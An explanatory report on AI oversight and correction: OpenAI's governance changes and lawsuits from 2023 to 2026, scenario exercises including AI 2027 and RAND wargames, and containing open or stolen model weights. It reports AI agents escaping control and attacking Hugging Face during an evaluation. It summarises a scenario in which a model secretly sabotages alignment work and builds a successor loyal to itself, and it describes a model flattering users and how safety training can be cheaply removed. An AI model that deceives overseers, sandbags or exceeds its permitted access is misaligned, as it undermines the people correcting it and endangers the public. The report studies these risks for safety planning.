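In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Losing the team damaged internal correction without changing anyone's formal authority. The board could still order a halt, but it had fewer specialists to tell it when one was necessary.

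Later that year, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. The company offered the team's members other jobs, but Campbell said about half the team left. She worried that the directors who joined after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

*OpenAI Report Card*, by a campaign group, counts four safety team closures in about two years, including the Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams. Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, and researchers can continue similar projects elsewhere in the company. Without published staff numbers, outsiders can't tell how much safety work remains. But researchers who move to a product team may have to raise objections with a manager who is also responsible for the launch date.

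### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for promises from the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions. The nonprofit still appoints and can remove those directors.

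In 2023, if OpenAI's board distrusted a safety report, it had no obvious response short of firing the chief executive. The committee can now delay a single model, a much smaller decision that staff are more likely to accept. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who monitor the agreement, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more information. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can work, although outsiders don't know how long the delays were or what prompted them.

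The committee's power over training is less clear. The memorandum mentions halting a release, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. The committee also oversees model development and has a contractual right to approve safety decisions. These powers may allow it to stop training too, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

The committee may also lack information. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about this before the attack in July.

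If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit's strongest response would be to remove the company's directors, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and would have to remove themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two directors serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, when it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026.

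### Resignations and lawsuits in 2026

OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that more resignations and public warnings by researchers followed, and that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a slowdown with its rivals. In 2023 the staff had defeated the board, but this time some of them pressed for more caution. The attack also put pressure on Altman, so it is hard to know how much the resignations influenced him. They may have helped slow the company down, but they also removed people who could have run the checks.

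States have also sued OpenAI. Florida accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California sued the company and its nonprofit on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

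A court has yet to rule on these allegations. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to improve its safeguards, and the order would bind the company whoever was running it. It would come slowly, though, since the state took about four months after the attack just to file the suit.

California has struggled to get information from OpenAI. Under the 2025 agreement, senior OpenAI staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, yet the state resorted to subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, a regulator with legal powers and a signed agreement still couldn't get a full list of incidents.

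### Would other protections have helped in 2023?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's independent directors had no financial stake either, so independence alone wasn't enough to protect them. The Trust also can't stop employees from leaving or replace a major investor's money. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and investors might use that provision in a dispute like OpenAI's.

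Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the Trust the more useful power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI's directors had no such review to show the staff. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms, as METR has done, if they leave out confidential details.

However, reviewers' comments may not arrive until 37 days after the board receives a report, because reviewers can receive it a week later and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. OpenAI's crisis lasted only five days. The Trust also normally hears about a decision only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have made it. The Trust has to approve the report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are already creating.

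Anonymous reporting helps staff raise problems that a manager wants to hide. OpenAI set up a hotline in 2024, and Anthropic lets staff choose who receives their report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic's policy requires one of the possible recipients to be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, the subject of OpenAI's 2023 dispute. OpenAI's directors heard such complaints but didn't present evidence that convinced everyone else. Anonymous complaints might not have helped with that, because the details are difficult to publish without exposing the person who complained.

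Limits on non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, take months rather than days to have an effect. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't sign such an agreement. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Anthropic promises that its agreements won't prevent anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that such a clause exists. Such limits make it easier for the public to learn why safety staff leave, though they wouldn't have changed the outcome in November 2023.

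Whistleblower law would probably not have helped either. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed in 2025, protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. A complaint that the chief executive misleads the board might not qualify, and directors aren't employees. The law better suits a case like the ignored warning of June 2026, when an engineer could have described a particular danger.

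SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so outsiders can check a model against a company's promises. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain considers this framework weaker than OpenAI's voluntary one, partly because it applies mainly to models released outside the company.

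### Signs that outsiders can check

Someone outside a developer can't watch its board meetings, but weakening checks often leave public traces. Most of these also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A safety team closes, or its head leaves, and nobody gets the same powers | Fewer people can spot a danger or stop it | The company moved the work to another team |
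| Directors or regulators learn about incidents from the press | Reports aren't reaching people who could act | Managers were still checking the facts |
| A model crosses a danger threshold before the company has written the safeguards for it | Nobody knows in advance what has to stop | The model improved faster than expected |
| Directors run companies that do business with the developer | A halt could cost them money | Experienced directors often have such ties |
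| The company prepares to sell shares to the public | A delay will hurt more investors | The sale raises money that could pay for a delay |

OpenAI showed all five between 2023 and 2026. In its 2025 framework, for example, the company promised an update before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical without having published one. The two directors who joined in July 2026 both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

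OpenAI's internal disputes are also unusually well documented, because a trial and several investigations exposed them. A developer without such a record may have stronger checks, or it may never have had to answer questions under oath. The most useful questions to ask any developer are when a safety reviewer last delayed a model that managers wanted to release, and what happened to the reviewer afterwards.

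## How one shock sets off another in scenario exercises

One external shock can set off another by changing the conditions that had been holding the second one back. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft during a dispute over who ran OpenAI, and Microsoft nearly gained the company's expertise.

The most discussed sequence begins when a rival steals a developer's model, which immediately shrinks the developer's lead. The developer's managers then cut the time for testing the next model to stay ahead. Shorter tests miss more faults, and by the time someone notices a fault, the harm may be impossible to undo.

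A shorter lead makes cuts in testing more likely but not certain, because the decision depends on the people in charge. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts such cuts, and many people at the leading companies seem to agree. In July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They had a reason to stress this pressure, since it was their argument for a joint slowdown. But OpenAI paused training by itself that September, even though it had no clear lead over Anthropic.

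### The chain of events in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group didn't think any good scenario had tried to play events all the way through. To prepare, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis around a table, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

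In January 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model private, and only a small group of its own people, a few dozen American officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do. In February the government adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract, but too late to stop China from stealing the weights that month. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer, so the White House finds out quickly.

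The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has moved 40 percent of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make several algorithmic breakthroughs. The resulting model, Agent-3, reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, so people can no longer check its reasoning by reading it. In May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on the models. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because officials fear they might leak. British government testers hear nothing about the new models, because their agreement with OpenBrain covers only public releases.

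Each of these security measures is a reasonable response to spying, but together they remove many of the people who might have noticed a fault in the model or argued for a halt. Planners can easily miss this effect if they test a plan only against theft.

By September in the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and didn't reliably distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 now secretly intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4 rather than the company. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. Adding random noise to the model improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception, though the probes are known for false alarms.

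The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to decide.

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but don't fix the fault. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust. In 2030, an AI descended from Agent-5 kills almost everyone.

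In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can't easily coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers. When the researchers question isolated copies, the copies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. The company loses its lead as a result, and it gains time only because the president makes five other American developers sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent.

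By the scenario's own figures, OpenBrain could have stopped for a few weeks to investigate and still been ahead. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, so it would probably need more than two months to repeat OpenBrain's last two months of work. Yet the characters who oppose a pause treat any slowdown as giving up the lead. Officials under pressure might well make the same mistake, so a correction plan should specify in advance how long a developer can pause without losing its lead.

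### Which steps the authors argue for

The story tells every step with equal confidence, but the authors give much more support for some than for others.

| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| China steals the weights | Argued, in a separate forecast about security. The choice of model and month is part of the story |
| American cyberattacks fail, and both sides prepare for war | Mostly narrated |
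| AI speeds up AI research | Argued, in a separate forecast, but the authors think the pace could be up to about five times slower or faster |
| Agent-3 stops reasoning in words | Argued as a guess about costs and benefits. The authors knew of no leading company that had done it |
| Agent-4 has goals of its own | Argued, in a supplement on AI goals that admits researchers have no consensus |
| OpenBrain finds evidence of this | Narrated. The authors think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch it |
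| The committee votes 6–4 | Narrated, and the endings show it going both ways |

The steps with the least support are about what people and governments do, and the success of a correction plan also depends on those actions. The authors wrote the bad ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown from the same starting point to show how people might stay in control, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

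Much of the criticism was about dates. One version of the authors' forecasting model assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Under this assumption, AI masters tasks of any length within 40 months, almost regardless of its starting ability. The model's short timelines therefore come largely from the assumed shape of the curve rather than data on what AI can do.

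In July 2025 the AI 2027 team postponed their median date for an AI that can replace the best programmers by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a graph that they had generated wrongly. Several newspapers then exaggerated the change in the forecast. The team had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought the chance was even) were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new medians. By that summer, the team's timelines had become slightly shorter, according to their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

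So far, the pace of research in the scenario doesn't look absurd. The latest version of Agent-1 can double the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. METR's October 2026 figure for Anthropic was close to that, at 1.9, although it measures overall capability and AI is only part of the cause. No real-world counterpart to the scenario's theft has been confirmed.

A more serious problem for planners is that a long story is unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each part is plausible. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is

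0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The authors call the scenario one of many possible futures. It is more useful as a source of causal links to check, such as the one between security clearances and the loss of safety staff, than as a single future to prepare for.

Some readers also worried that depicting a race with China so vividly would encourage a real one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the authors instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making developers more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

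### Games with real players

In a written scenario, the authors decide what everyone does, whereas in a game the players decide and may do things the designers didn't expect.

Intelligence Rising is a long-running example. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained stricter rules in 2019, and its facilitators had overseen 43 games by the summer of 2024. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each turn, they choose their research and policies, and the facilitators work out the results.

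Racing tended to make these games unstable. Players often reached international agreements, but they were hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises sometimes changed the direction of the whole game. These patterns resemble the links in *AI 2027*, and they came from players who had real choices to make.

The findings are the facilitators' impressions, though, rather than a count of how each game ended. An independent party questioned them in a structured way, which helps, but people still tend to remember the games that fit their expectations. The findings therefore don't show how often a theft led to a race, or how often a race began without one.

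RAND's exercises are shorter and start in the middle of a crisis. Players act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and they face a scenario that is both an emergency and a sign of where AI is heading. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per session. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

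*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario. The scenario opens with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says its own model has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

Players had to decide how much of this to believe, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Their recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

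The exercise suggests that an unconfirmed belief about a rival can start a crash program. A convincing report of a program in China might be enough, even if no such program exists. A developer's plan could therefore fail because of a false alarm, however well the developer secures its own weights.

Players in other RAND sessions lacked things they needed. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes proposals for monitoring the spread of dangerous AI and for earlier warning of biological threats. All of these would be hard to create during an emergency.

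Plans also fail in scenario exercises because of events that the planners consider outside their responsibility. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test their campaigns against the arrival of AGI. *AGI Animals Wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. The same could happen to an AI safety team whose plan covers only its own model.

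### What exercises can and can't show

One session can be enough to reveal a gap in a plan. Suppose a developer expects a regulator to order a halt, and the person playing the regulator asks which law allows it. If nobody can name one, the plan lacks an authority it depends on, however unlikely the rest of the scenario was. Games are also a good way to find out when two teams are counting on the same official or data centre.

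Scenario exercises can't show how likely a chain of shocks is. RAND's designers started with a crisis, so the players didn't choose to have one, and Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". There are also few sessions. For example, if players started a crash program in four of six sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent, even if the sessions were a fair sample of real crises, which they aren't.

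Designers also influence the results in less obvious ways. They decide which actions the rules allow, how well theft works and what happens when someone builds an unsafe AI. If the rules make theft easy and agreements hard to verify, players will steal and distrust each other, and the designers may mistake this for a finding about the world. Players have a couple of hours and nothing at stake, whereas real officials would have more time and advisers but would risk their careers and perhaps a war.

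Another problem is that some players may already know *AI 2027*. Exercises helped shape the scenario, which then became famous enough that Vice President JD Vance read it. Players who have read it may expect China to steal the weights and act accordingly, so a later game that ends the same way is weaker evidence than it seems.

A tester can reduce these biases by running the same game with and without the opening theft, using different groups of players. If both versions end in a race, the theft probably wasn't the cause. The tester can also include players who haven't read the well-known scenarios and ask someone who disagrees with the designers to write some of the rules.

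### An event tree with linked shocks

An event tree starts with one possible event and branches at each later one. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that whole sequence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a plan has to last two years, and three shocks could happen in that time. A rival state might steal the model, the developer's government might start a crash program, and researchers might make an algorithmic breakthrough. Each shock removes one correction option in this example, which keeps the scenario tree small. The developer can't withdraw the stolen copy, the crash program leaves no time for tests between steps, and the breakthrough leads to a model that may not accept correction as its predecessors did.

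Each shock has a 20 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of losing all three options is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that a theft raises the chance of a crash program to 50 percent, and that a crash program, with its extra money and chips, raises the chance of a breakthrough to 50 percent. To make the comparison fair, each shock should still have a 20 percent chance overall. The chance of a crash program without a theft therefore has to fall to 12.5 percent:

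(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.125) = 0.2

The chance of a breakthrough without a crash program falls to 12.5 percent for the same reason. The branch on which everything goes wrong now has a probability of

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5 percent, which is more than six times as high, although no single shock has become more common.

| Shocks in two years | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 61.25% |
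| One | 38.4% | 22.5% |
| Two | 9.6% | 11.25% |
| All three | 0.8% | 5% |

Linked shocks also make both total failure and years without any shocks more likely, so a developer that gets through two quiet years might be too quick to conclude that its plan is sound.

Even if each shock raises the chance of the next to only 30 percent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, more than twice what it would be if the shocks were independent.

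The tree can also help a developer decide what to fix. With the stronger links, better security that halves the chance of theft lowers the chance of losing everything from 5 percent to 2.5. Suppose instead that theft stays as likely as before, but the government has already agreed on a calmer response, so that a theft no longer makes a crash program more likely than the 12.5 percent it would be otherwise. The chance of losing everything is then

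0.2 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25 percent. In this example, preparing the government's response does more good than halving the risk of theft, even though it does nothing to keep the thief out.

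## What can still be corrected after the weights have spread

Once copies of a model are outside its developer's control, nobody can be sure of recovering them all. People can still limit what those copies do, and a correction plan that accounts for theft or open release has to rely on those limits.

Two of OpenAI's releases show how much control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chat models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault,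 OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch.

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer's safety tests also stop being a reliable guide, because the tests were run on the original model and anyone can alter a copy. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing.

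### One thief or everyone

If only one thief has the weights, it may be possible to contain them. The thief may keep the model secret because it is worth more if nobody else has it. Police might find the server, or a government might sabotage it. But nobody could confirm that the thief had made no other copies, so a tester should count a successful raid as a delay in the model's spread, not as a recall.

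Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, raids are pointless, because thousands of people in many countries may have copies. These people also help each other. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides those who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of the model's developer. An ordinary user can't retrain a very large model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A safeguard in a public model therefore has to withstand the most skilled group that is willing to share its work.

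Bengio and colleagues point out that a stolen closed model may have none of the protections that developers build into models they plan to publish, so a theft can be worse than an open release in this respect. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a thief has no customers or reputation to lose.

### Safeguards inside the weights

A filter that runs alongside a model is easy to remove, so any safeguard that stays with a copy has to be in the weights. The most promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents on subjects such as biological weapons from the training text before training.

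The best-known test of filtering a model's training text is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and others. According to Casper and colleagues, its filter needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered text resist harmful retraining far better than models patched afterwards, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage in resistance at about ten times.

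Filtering training data has limits. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents along with the harmful ones, which could make a model less useful to biologists. A model may also still use the removed documents if someone supplies them in its prompt. Results depend on how developers build the filter, and one version had little effect on gpt-oss.

Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It does much less to prevent simple behaviour such as offensive language. Nobody yet knows whether it can work against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills, including strong programming. This gap is serious because hacking is where open models have most clearly become dangerous.

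A developer has to filter the text before training, so it can't do this in response to a theft. But a thief can't switch the protection off, which gives developers a reason to use it even in models they never intend to publish. The drawback is that legitimate customers may want the knowledge that the filter removes.

The other approach is to make a finished model hard to alter. "Unlearning", for example, is extra training meant to make a model forget something dangerous. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues cite work that reversed it with only ten examples, all unrelated to the forgotten subject. This suggests that the unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

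Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining expensive. This may stop a lone criminal, but not a state. Researchers are also trying to confine a dangerous skill to a separate part of the model that the developer could leave out of the published version. So far they have done this only on a small scale.

A tester should ask what happened when someone tried to retrain the model to cause harm. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing it and reported that the altered versions didn't reach its thresholds for high capability. That result is much better evidence than a count of refused requests, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried. Someone who finds a better method later could still use it, because the weights will remain public.

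### Hosting sites, cloud companies and courts

Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which can remove a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere, and altered versions often reappear without the original's restrictions on use. Quick removal is still worthwhile because people make more copies the longer a model stays available.

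Running copies of a model also takes chips, and a few cloud companies own a large share of them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, suggest that these companies should check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. Their example is Amazon's cloud service, which stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But Parler was a public website with known owners, whereas a criminal can rent chips under a false name or buy a server.

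Checks on customers work best against people who need thousands of chips. They do little about a criminal group with one server, and the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues note that training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or

200^(1/4) ≈ 3.8

times cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's findings, includes one from 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

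In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI director Helen Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can realistically limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, and the best models will keep needing such clusters. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous while the equipment it requires gets cheaper. A government trying to keep that ability from everyone would have to watch more and more people, and would still fail. Toner compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect.

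Courts and police can punish people who misuse a model, but only if investigators can identify them, which records from cloud companies would help them do. Researchers can also mark a model's weights, or work out which original an altered copy came from, although a skilled person can defeat both methods. It is unclear who is responsible when one person publishes a model, a second removes its safeguards and a third uses it in a crime.

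Licence terms are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. The law has most influence over companies that can be located and have something to lose, such as hosting sites and resellers, and little over a foreign state or a terrorist who expects to die.

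### Defences around the targets

The remaining defences limit the harm done with the model, without trying to control the model itself. Someone who gets instructions for making a dangerous virus still needs the materials, and companies that make custom DNA can screen orders. A hospital can divide its computer network so that an attack on one part doesn't spread, and keep backups offline.

Bengio and colleagues sort such measures by when they help. Some make an attack less likely to succeed, others keep essential services running during it, and others speed up recovery or leave society better prepared for the next attack. All of them work equally well whether the attacker's model was stolen, published or built from scratch. A correction plan can therefore still rely on them after the weights have spread, just as Fukushima could still rely on the generator that stood above the flood.

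There is little evidence of how well measures for limiting harm work against attacks that use AI. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but many other measures are new or untested. Measures can also depend on each other in ways that nobody notices beforehand. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for example, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

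Funding for this work is also short, partly because the benefits go to everyone, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect society's systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience to AI, which could ease the shortage if a large part of it goes to such work.

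### The adaptation buffer

Defences like these take months or years to build, so it matters how much warning people get. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, people can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

Pilz and colleagues explain why there is usually such a period. When training becomes more efficient, a small group can afford a model that only leading developers could afford before. But the leaders benefit from the same improvement and can train a better one. They therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and when others catch up with their old model, the leaders have a stronger one to use in defence. This advantage shrinks if models approach a performance limit on a task, though a company with more chips can still run more copies.

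The buffer is longer if people see the capability coming sooner, for example through developers' tests. Delaying its spread also lengthens the buffer, so even a short delay by an open developer helps. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before offering it more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write that account, so it isn't independent, but the order of release is a useful example.

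Closed models can help during the buffer by finding flaws before attackers do. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview for this in spring 2026. Google also said that in 2025 its AI agent Big Sleep helped stop criminals from exploiting a flaw.

A better model doesn't always give the defender an advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. In such fields, they think governments may have to restrict the capability itself, at least for a while. Defenders may also need legal permission before an AI system can act on someone else's network.

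Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work, and she is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly and greatly improve the hacking abilities of models that have already spread. Such an algorithmic breakthrough would improve copies that nobody can recall and could end a buffer early.

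### When a repair helps the attacker

Using the buffer to find and fix flaws can also help attackers, who can compare a program before and after an update to learn where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is still vulnerable. This mattered less in the past because turning such a clue into a working attack took time and rare skill.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Anthropic found much the same with its own models and concluded that people who haven't yet updated face a much larger threat than before.

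Companies are slow to install updates. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon figures that put the median time to fix critical flaws at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. It also quotes a researcher who saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. At those speeds, a typical company would be exposed for more than 42 of the 43 days.

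This weakens the case for the adaptation buffer but does not refute it. A strong model can find many flaws in a few months, but each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. If defenders find flaws faster than users install the fixes, the users who update last could be worse off than if nobody had looked. Keeping the flaws secret does not solve this, because attackers with a similar model will eventually find them.

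Defenders should spend more of the buffer on delivering repairs. Automatic updates shorten the dangerous period for everyone who can use them. Divided networks and offline backups help with machines that can't update quickly, such as hospital equipment, whichever flaw the attacker uses. Open-source developers often keep a new flaw secret for a while so that the people who need to fix it can prepare, but they may have to change this practice. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison relaying the point that it looks incompatible with such fast attacks.

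Axios reports that, in the next two to three years, attackers are expected to start automating their work before defenders benefit from AI. If so, a correction plan for those years should assume that some attacks will succeed.

### The case for open weights

Many people publish weights deliberately and for good reasons, though this report has so far treated their spread as a loss. Correction depends on noticing mistakes, and more people can look for them in an open model. Outsiders can study it far more closely than a model they can only query, and they can check whether the developer's claims are true. Some research on how models work requires the weights. Casper and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the risks, say that DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

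Open models also spread power. If only three or four companies have capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, politics and competence. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. People who speak a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Özcan and colleagues think the economic benefits could be large, though they admit few studies have measured them for advanced AI.

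In July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's models were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In terms of common-mode failure, the open model was an independent safeguard, because no provider can cut off a model that runs on the victim's own servers. A closed model might also have helped, but a company under attack from a closed developer's systems has an obvious reason not to depend on that developer.

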